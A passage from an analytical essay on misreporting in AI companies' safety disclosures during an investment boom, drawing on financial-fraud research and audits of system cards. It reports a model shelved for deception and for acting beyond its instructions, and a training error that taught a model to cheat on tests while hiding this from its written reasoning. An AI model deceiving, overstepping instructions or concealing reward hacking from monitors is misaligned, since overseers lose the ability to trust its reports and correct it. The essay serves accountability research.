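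Investors also had a contractual remedy. Sellers commonly promised to buy back loans that they had materially misdescribed, but investors did not strictly enforce these promises until after the crisis. In Brooks's *Fraud Revealed as Key to Financial Crash*, Griffin says that most of the evidence of fraud emerged three to ten years after the crisis, when it was often too late to sue. The same weakness could affect AI companies' disclosures. A test plan that a developer registers in advance can serve as a check on its system card, but only if someone has the job of comparing the two and publishing the differences.

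Optional verification also lets people who exaggerate avoid being checked. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* (Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida, 2016) found that most of the extra risk in loans with little documentation came from borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to. These borrowers were also more likely to exaggerate it. Requiring proof from everyone would prevent this, but it would hurt honest people whose claims are hard to document. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida expected that later rules, which all but eliminated such loans, would leave some self-employed people unable to borrow.

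## Whether safety disclosures resemble financial reports

The third premise is that AI companies' safety disclosures share three features that make financial reports vulnerable to misreporting in a boom. The company wants something that depends on what its readers conclude. A boom makes those readers less careful. The readers could learn the truth by checking, and would sometimes find it worth checking.

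If readers can never check a safety disclosure, the argument that booms hide misreporting does not apply to it, but the case for outside checks is stronger. Povel and colleagues found that fraud clusters in good times only if investors can afford to check at other times. Readers who can never check are equally unprotected in booms and slumps.

Safety disclosures have several kinds of reader, and the three features apply to some more than others. The judgements below are rough, and only the one about investors is based on direct research into booms.

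| Reader | What the company wants | Does a boom reduce their care? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Capital on good terms | Probably | High, except for the largest investors |
| Business customers | Sales | Possibly | Low for everyday performance, high for rare failures |
| Regulators | Freedom to release models | Unclear | High without access to records |
| The company's own staff | Approval of a release | Possibly | Low for those who can see the test results |
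| The public | Trust | Unclear | Too high for almost everyone |

### Investors and harm to other people

Investors have good reason to read claims about a model's capabilities closely, because its performance largely determines what it can earn, but they have less reason to read about its hazards. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related filings in which American public companies announced significant events between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop leading models, so the filings are only indirect evidence of what investors in AI developers want to know.

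American securities law reinforces this focus by requiring public companies to disclose what is material to investors. Harm to people outside a company is material only to the extent that it might cost investors money. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and did not have to file regular reports, although the rules against fraud applied to them. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

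*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a market failure in which an investor's expected return leaves out harm to third parties unless the company has to pay for it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a safety report hides a serious fault, which would cause $100 million of harm, including $2 million to the investor. A $200,000 check would prevent that harm. The check would save the investor only $100,000 on average, so the investor skips it, even though it would prevent an average of $5 million in total harm, 25 times its cost. Investors would therefore check safety reports too little even outside investment booms.

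A boom may make this worse by changing how much investors dislike risk. Tomei and colleagues calculate the value of an investment as:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is its standard deviation, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose a safety check costs $5 million and would cut the standard deviation from $60 million to $40 million. That reduction is worth $10 million to an investor with a λ of 0.5, but only $4 million, less than the check costs, to an investor with a λ of 0.2. Tomei and colleagues argue that λ is low when investors are excited about AI, though they do not measure it. If they are right, investors could check less in a boom even if their estimate of the danger had not changed.

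### Customers, regulators, staff and the public

Customers care about safety when a failure would hurt their own business. Tomei and colleagues report that large companies are unsure how to measure AI's risks, and that this uncertainty is a major barrier to adopting it. Some AI providers have responded by offering unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses. An indemnity gives the provider a reason to prevent failures but reduces the customer's incentive to look for them.

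Customers can easily test everyday performance by trying a model on their own work, but rare failures are much harder to detect. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a customer needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A boom might make customers less careful if they fear that competitors will adopt AI first.

Regulators do not profit when share prices rise, so under the theory they have no direct reason to relax their scrutiny. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that technology companies were facing new pressure in September 2026, in the middle of the boom, to answer for the abuse of their models. But regulators' attention does vary. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, seems to have looked harder for fraud after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. A larger difficulty for regulators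 is that a developer holds most of the evidence.

A developer's staff see the test results first, and some help decide whether to release a model. They can easily check a draft system card against the original data. But, as with accounting fraud, staff who own shares have more to lose by objecting during a boom. Members of the public lack access to the data and have no personal reason to pay for a check that would benefit everyone, so they depend on others to do it.

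The premise therefore holds better for capability claims, which investors and customers use much like financial reports, than for reports about hazards. Regulators and the public care most about hazard reports, and there is little evidence that a boom makes these readers less careful. They also have difficulty checking the reports, whether or not there is a boom.

### Exaggeration in both directions

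Companies that misreport their accounts usually overstate their profits, as Povel and colleagues note about American enforcement cases. AI companies have a similar incentive to overstate how well their models perform. They usually have an incentive to understate hazards, because a bad result can frighten customers, delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

But a frightening ability can also attract money. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, which cost money, but customers also learned from it that Astra was exceptionally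 good at security work. On 5 November, OpenAI launched a product called GPT-6 Cyber, according to its *Safety* news page.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI exaggerated Astra's abilities, but a reader cannot tell from the company's incentives whether it would be more likely to overstate or understate them. A developer that wanted to avoid the "Critical" level could test a model half-heartedly, while one that wanted attention could give the model unusually generous help during testing. Companies have a more consistent incentive to understate deception and weak safeguards, because few customers would pay extra for a model that deceives its users or is poorly safeguarded.

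### If investors would pay anyway

Investors may be so keen on AI that they would fund the leading companies regardless of their safety disclosures. Anthropic's warnings about safety risks, for example, did not prevent its record share offering. If investors do behave this way, the market would resemble the model's Fund-Everything regime, in which bad firms have no reason to cheat.

This objection is largely right about investors and hazards, but other people's decisions still depend on the reports. Under a safety framework, an unwelcome test result can hold back a product even if every investor would have ignored it. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month, and a certain result would delay it by two months. The people writing up that result know that $1 billion of revenue depends on it. The result might also lead customers to refuse to buy the model or regulators to restrict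 it.

A boom also strengthens this incentive, but through competition rather than investor carelessness. A company that delays can lose more customers when its rivals are well funded. The studies of fraud in booms were not designed to measure this effect, so they offer little guidance about its size. The argument about booms therefore has weaker support for hazards than for capability claims.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

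AI companies also publish bad news about themselves, and sometimes act on it at their own expense. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's own researchers raised these concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

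Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI a good deal. The model was due in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026) notes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had also volunteered bad news in August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed a recent security incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level.

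A company that cared only about looking good could have run weaker tests or released the model anyway. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, and better evidence than a reassuring paragraph in a system card.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions is weaker evidence about hazards that customers would not notice. Such a model annoys paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A model that gives slightly too much help to someone building a biological weapon would seem fine to almost every customer.

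OpenAI also had something to gain from the announcement. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new flagship model to sell. The Wall Street Journal, which Jain had spoken to, broke the news a day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump in Washington. On the same day as the news, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A visible act of caution supports that argument. These benefits don't make the decision insincere, but they mean OpenAI might not act the same way when nobody is watching.

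The public also sees only the cancellations, not the results that a developer judged acceptable. If a company cancelled one model, outsiders could not tell whether it had found serious problems in only that model or in two others as well.

### Why silence does not reveal everything

Around 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed an argument implying that companies cannot gain by hiding bad results, because readers will notice the omission and assume the worst. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them, and a buyer who understands the salesman's motives. In equilibrium, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

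Suppose five developers have safeguards that block 95%, 80%, 65%, 50% and 35% of attacks. Readers know these five figures but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, readers credit each with the average, 65%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. The other three average 50%, so the developer at 65% publishes too. The last two average 42.5%, so the developer at 50% publishes. Readers can then infer that the last developer's safeguard blocks only 35%.

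The argument fails if readers cannot tell whether a company has any evidence to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having tested its safeguard, and all five levels are equally likely. A silent developer may then have a poor result or no result at all. If developers hide results of 35% and 50%, readers should credit a silent developer with:

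(0.5 × 65 + 0.2 × 42.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) = 58.6%

The first term covers the half of developers that ran no test, whose safeguards average 65%. The second covers the 20% that tested and got 35% or 50%. Those developers benefit from staying silent, because readers then assume 58.6%, which is better than either result. If readers instead thought that 90% of developers had run the test, they would assume only about 46% for a silent developer, and only developers with the worst result would hide it.

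In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that a company withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information. A public list of the tests a developer has run should therefore reduce selective reporting, even if the list contains no results.

Optimism has the opposite effect. Suppose readers believe that 40% of developers have the best safeguard, 20% have each of the next two, and 10% have each of the worst two. With a 50% chance that a developer has run the test, readers now credit a silent developer with 69%, so developers with a result of 65% hide it too. If the optimism is mistaken and the five levels are still equally common, 60% of developers with results hide them, up from 40%. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI companies, but it is another way a boom could encourage selective reporting, and it involves no false statements.

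The argument also requires that readers can verify what a company publishes. Milgrom assumes that product demonstrations or advertising laws rule out lies, and that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He acknowledges that this is extreme. Outsiders can repeat a public programming test on a released model, but they can't verify from a system card that the developer reported every test it ran, or that its staff searched hard for weaknesses. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, also assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements, but notes that many other studies assume nobody would believe such announcements without a costly signal. Cancelling a valuable model may be such a signal, but most safety claims come without one.

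Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and puts the ten best results in its summary, the lowest of which is 90%. A reader should then assume that the other 30 results are 90% or lower, but can do so only if they know that there were 40 tests. Milgrom suggests studying a buyer who does not know how many facts there are, but does not analyse that case.

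Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants could choose whether to share private information with others. These participants usually disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. On average, the participants who withheld information accurately predicted this lack of scepticism. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn which results a developer left out.

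### What a crash would not expose

False profits bring in no cash, so a company that invents them eventually has to cover the gap by borrowing or selling shares. When a crash cuts off that funding, the company may fail, and its creditors then examine the books. Many accounting frauds come to light this way, even if nobody was looking for them.

A false safety claim does not drain a developer's cash. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may cost no more to run than one that works, and skipping a test saves money, so a false claim can last through both the boom and the crash. A crash could even make the problem worse if a developer short of money cuts its safety work but keeps publishing the same assurances.

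Users who try to defeat a model's safeguards are in effect inspecting it, and shareholders have no equivalent way to test a company's accounts. But users can examine only the models they can access. They cannot see whether a developer followed its own procedures before release, and a criminal who finds a weakness has no reason to report it.

A developer may learn the limits of a safeguard only when something goes wrong. A July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its models, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The incident does not show that OpenAI had misreported anything.

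This difference weakens deterrence, because a manager who overstates a safeguard does not have to worry that the next downturn will expose it. It also slows learning, because investors start checking again after a crash, while readers of safety disclosures may see only that no disaster has happened, which is weak evidence when disasters are rare.

Suppose a sound safeguard has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a defective one has a 3% chance. A reader who is 80% sure that a safeguard is sound should be only 82% sure after five years without an accident. A careless reader might take those five years as proof that it is sound. If the safeguard is defective, an accident will eventually reveal the mistake, but the people it harms may never have read the disclosure.

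Researchers would also have less evidence to learn from. A fall in AI share prices would not by itself lead anyone to re-examine old system cards as closely as journalists and new auditors examined Arthur Andersen's former clients. The share of safety disclosures that are false will therefore stay unknown unless someone deliberately checks them.

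## What checks of published AI claims have found

Several groups have checked what AI companies publish. They found many disclosures that were missing, late, vague or short on evidence, but few that were provably false. The small number of provably false disclosures is weak reassurance, because nearly all the checks compared a document with a list of what it should contain. Checking whether the statements are true would require repeating the developer's tests or reading the developer's internal records.

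The table lists six types of fault, starting with the easiest to detect. "Documented" means that outsiders can confirm the fault from public material.

| Fault | In safety disclosures | In capability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | Documented | Rare, since companies advertise their scores |
| Published late | Documented | Rare, for the same reason |
| Claim without evidence | Documented and common | Documented and common |
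| Weak test | Documented in some cases | Suspected, but developers disclose too little to tell |
| Favourable selection | Suspected | Private testing documented, its effect disputed |
| False statement | No reliable count | Alleged, mostly in legal cases about AI products |

### Missing and late reports

In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models especially good at programming, without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, and so would not get a separate card. The explanation is coherent, but it lets the company decide which of its models need a card.

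Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most powerful model, weeks before it published a report on the model's risks. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, write that one AI governance expert called the eventual report "meager" and "worrisome". Google said the first version was an experimental release. The campaign group PauseAI rejects this kind of defence and alleges, in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that the release broke promises Google made to governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The delay is documented, and people who used the model in those weeks did so without a risk report, whatever the release was called. The breach is only alleged, and it depends partly on whether an experimental release counts as a release.

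Some developers have no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares and grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index lists three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, as having no framework, and describes Z.ai and Alibaba as deferring to government regulation instead.

These cases show that reports can be missing or late, but not how often this happens. To measure the rate, someone would need a full list of model releases with the date of each card. That list would be easy to compile for public releases but impossible for models that a company uses only internally, since outsiders may not know they exist.

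### Safety claims without evidence

The most direct measurement of unsupported claims comes from Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, test results and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) on a three-point scale. The middle row below is the total minus the two published figures.

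| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

An unsubstantiated claim can still be true. Suppose two developers both write that they tested a model for harmful advice, but one ran the test without publishing results and the other never ran it. Both claims would get the lowest grade, though only the second is false. The study therefore measures how much readers have to take on trust, which is more for safety than for other subjects.

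The sample also limits what the figures show about the leading companies. The claims come from 68 model cards (short documents that accompany a model) on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one, and from 24 reports by HELM, a testing project at Stanford University. A leading developer's system card is very different. The one for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, for instance, is 124 pages long. Its claims might be better supported than those on a typical Hugging Face page, or just more numerous.

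The overall figure of 38.1% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The true uncertainty could be larger, because claims in the same card probably tend to be good or bad together, and the sample contains only 92 documents.

Two other studies of model cards found a similar weakness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% described the model's design and how its developers measured performance, while about 65% mentioned safety testing, often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. This warning applies to almost every model, so it does not help a reader choose between them.

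The second study also found that the amount of safety language in a card depended more on who developed the model than on how many people downloaded it. The most popular models did not have the fullest cards, though they should have if demand from users drove companies to document safety. This is some evidence that users do not press for better documentation, although popular models may also come from developers whose reputation users already trust.

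For the leading companies, the closest equivalent is a qualitative study, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026). Samadi read eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release the model. Sometimes an outsider could, as with Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Meta says there that the model probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards, and that the safeguards lowered the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Readers can see that the conclusion depends on the safeguards, so they know which evidence to ask for.

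In other documents the reasoning is harder to trace. Google's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but the definitions are in a separate report. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o condensed its main tests into risk ratings for a few categories and rated the model "medium" overall because that was its highest rating in any category. A reader may remember the rating without learning how OpenAI arrived at it. Samadi did not score the documents or have a second person read them, so the study illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

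### Promises too vague to break

Companies make promises about the future in their safety frameworks, and checking whether they kept them is possible only if the promises are specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

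Many frameworks let companies decide later whether to take major steps such as pausing development. They use phrases like "may consider" for those steps and words like "severe" for the risks that would trigger them. No company scored as much as 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Almost nothing a company does could break commitments this vague, so a shortage of proven breaches is partly a result of how the companies wrote their frameworks.

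Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They also scored what the companies' documents promise, not what the companies do, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly, while a careless one could score well by copying the right sentences. But inexperience cannot explain the whole gap, because a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%.

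Companies also revise their promises. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Changing a pledge is not misreporting if the company announces the change before acting on it. But because pledges can change, a safety framework is poor evidence of what a company will do in a year, especially if its rivals are well funded.

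Even fairly concrete promises are hard to check. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

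A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have acted on the commitment. This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies averaged 17% on it, and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven largely do not develop models, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The low scores show that the public could not verify the promises, and the White House had not assigned anyone to monitor them.

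### Grading whole companies

The AI Safety Index, the broadest of these checks, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

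These grades cover much more than the quality of reports, including how companies handle military uses of AI and whether they support outside research. The information-sharing grade seems most relevant here. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. But three of the grade's ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and its position on safety regulation. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute even if its reports were flawless.

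The survey also makes the grades harder to interpret, because the five companies that answered it are the five with the highest overall scores. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving the experts more to credit. The published grades are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of As and Fs.

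The index is still useful for finding gaps between companies. For example, the experts criticised xAI for publishing no results on whether its models could automate AI research, and for having no procedure that connected its danger thresholds to release decisions. These criticisms are specific enough to check. The experts also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' conduct, a broader claim that is much harder to test because it is a judgement about sincerity.

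### Tests that find too little

A developer can report a safety test accurately and still mislead readers if the test was too weak to find the danger. Weak tests cast more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. A model that helps a tester break into a network has that ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the tester may have used poor instructions or given up too soon.

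OpenAI acknowledged this in the card for its o1 model. As Samadi notes, OpenAI described its results on dangerous abilities as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer attempts could reveal more. It also warned that it had tested a near-final version, so the released model might perform differently. Similarly, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

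Outsiders can rarely judge how much effort a developer put into its tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies usually publish results on their models' abilities and risks, but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside assessors examine a model before release.

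### Checking capability scores

Few people check capability claims, though these should be easier to check because anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

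When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences do not show that developers exaggerate, because scores obtained under different conditions can differ and still be correct. For example, a model with an even chance of solving each problem on any attempt will score 50% with one attempt per problem and 75% with two. To test for exaggeration, researchers would have to check whether developers usually report higher scores than independent testers do under identical conditions.

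Differences between a developer's score and an outsider's are hard to interpret because the test conditions are usually missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers had filled in none. Some gaps may have arisen when contributors copied results into the database, so the original announcements could contain more detail.

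A developer's training data is another hidden condition. If the data included the benchmark's questions, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68%:

(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 60%) = 68%

An outsider who repeats the test will also get 68%, so independent testing won't reveal this fault. Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies they studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

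The best-known evidence of favourable selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed the study, saying that any developer could test models in advance and that they published scores only for models the developer had released.

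The reply answers part of the criticism. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. Fresh votes on the released version would remove that luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that best suits the leaderboard's voters, which may not be the one that works best for customers. The private testing is documented, but how much it distorted the rankings remains in dispute.

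In a more recent case, Google unveiled its flagship model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The same day, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 53 points on its index of benchmarks (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. A day later, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered complaints that Argon did worse in real use than its scores suggested, which Google rejected.

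Both could be right. The independent score is good evidence that Google did not invent Argon's high results, but benchmarks cover only some of what customers do with a model. At that point Google had given access only to selected users, so most readers could not try Argon themselves.

### Why false statements are so hard to count

No published study appears to have compared a representative sample of system-card claims with the developers' own records. Regulators and investors have brought legal cases over exaggerated claims about AI products, but like exposed accounting frauds, these cases are a poor guide to how often misreporting occurs. A list of known cases involving safety disclosures would be short, because the company that made a claim usually holds the evidence that could prove it false.

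Adding up the scores from the studies above would not fill this gap. The more a company publishes, the more chances it has to make a false statement, so a ranking by fewest proven errors could put a company that publishes nothing first.

### Mistakes that companies disclosed

Disclosing bad news that outsiders could not have found is some of the best evidence of honesty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in a training run at Google. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating, for example by passing a programming test without solving the problem. In this run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

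Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Argon's safety report. During training, the model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

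Google could have left this out without anyone outside the company knowing. But disclosing it did the company little harm, because the run was small and not part of any model that Google sells, and the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The disclosure is good evidence that Google's safety staff can publish an embarrassing result, but weaker evidence that the company would publish one that threatened a product.

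Anthropic disclosed a similar mistake in models that it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the case (CoT means "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning). The system that scored Claude Mythos Preview during training could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes, so training may have taught the model to make that reasoning look good. The same error had affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error of this kind in the Opus 4.6 system card.

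Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, praised Anthropic for reporting the errors but criticised it for letting them happen. It argued that checking 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, there is only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that 100 random episodes include no faulty ones. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

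The case also shows how a developer can mislead readers without knowing it. Anthropic could not have warned readers of the earlier models' system cards about an error it had not noticed, so they may have trusted the models' written reasoning too much. The harm was probably limited because, according to Redwood, Anthropic did not rely much on this reasoning to assess the risks. A legal penalty for lying would not have prevented the omission, but a routine check of the training process might have.

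Disclosing mistakes can make a company look worse than its rivals. Anthropic attracted an article about its "inadequate processes" because it had looked for the error and published it. A developer that never looked would have avoided that coverage. If readers punish disclosed mistakes more than silence, companies have a reason to look less carefully, whether or not money is plentiful.

### Whether reporting has worsened as investment grew

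Wan and colleagues' index is the longest series of measurements. It scores companies out of 100 for disclosing how they build, test and distribute their models. The average score rose sharply in 2024 and fell back in 2025, but the method changed each time.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers used only information that was already public |
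| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but companies submitted their own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | New indicators; researchers gathered the information for six companies themselves |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies for reports, in which the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Part of the fall in 2025 came from changes to the index, which added low-scoring companies such as xAI and replaced many of its questions.

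Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes one of these problems. Most of their scores fell: Mistral's by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Mistral had stopped submitting a report, which could explain much of its fall. Meta and OpenAI still submitted reports, so either they disclosed less or the new questions were harder for them. A few changes are unambiguous. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

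The decline therefore seems partly real but mostly unrelated to safety. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Competition and copyright lawsuits give them reasons to hide the first two, even if they describe every hazard honestly.

The AI Safety Index kept its questions more stable, with 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition, in winter 2025. Among the eight companies graded in both editions, four grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. This suggests a slight decline while investment grew quickly. But a drop as small as OpenAI's, from C+ to C, could reflect a change in the experts' mood or the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

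Other evidence is mixed. Leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause, but several have published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Investment, regulation, competition and the models' abilities all grew at the same time, so a trend in either direction would not show which of them had caused it.

Researchers also can't compare system cards across several booms and slumps, as they can with company accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4 card, published in 2023, helped establish the system card as a type of document, so nearly all system cards come from part of a single AI investment boom.

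With better data, researchers could still answer a narrower question, whether developers' benchmark scores have become more inflated since 2023, by rerunning old benchmarks on models whose weights are public. The missing test settings would make this harder but not impossible. For safety claims, an assessor with access to company records could draw claims at random from each year's system cards and compare them with the original test results. A random sample would include claims that nobody had reason to doubt, so the assessor would not mistake a change in suspicion for a change in honesty.

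Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of claims were misleading in one period and 12.5% in another, an increase similar to the effect of a moderately hot market on start-ups and public companies. Researchers would need to verify about 2,500 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if misleading claims cluster in particular cards. Mahule's study graded 412 claims, and assessed only whether the developer had provided support for them.

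## Selective reporting and registering tests in advance

An assessor who checked a random sample of system-card claims against the developers' records would catch false claims but miss selective reporting, because every published claim may be true and the sample cannot include results that a developer left out. To notice those omissions, the assessor needs a list of the tests that the developer planned and ran.

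### The advantage of choosing among several tests

Suppose a new model is dangerous but has a 10% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test. The versions might differ in how testers word the questions, which tools they give the model, or how they score its answers. A developer runs five independent versions and publishes the most favourable result. That result is reassuring unless all five versions reveal the danger, so the chance of a reassuring result is:

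1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

With 20 versions, it would be 88%. Selective reporting doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff who already believe the model is safe may sincerely conclude that the alarming versions were badly designed.

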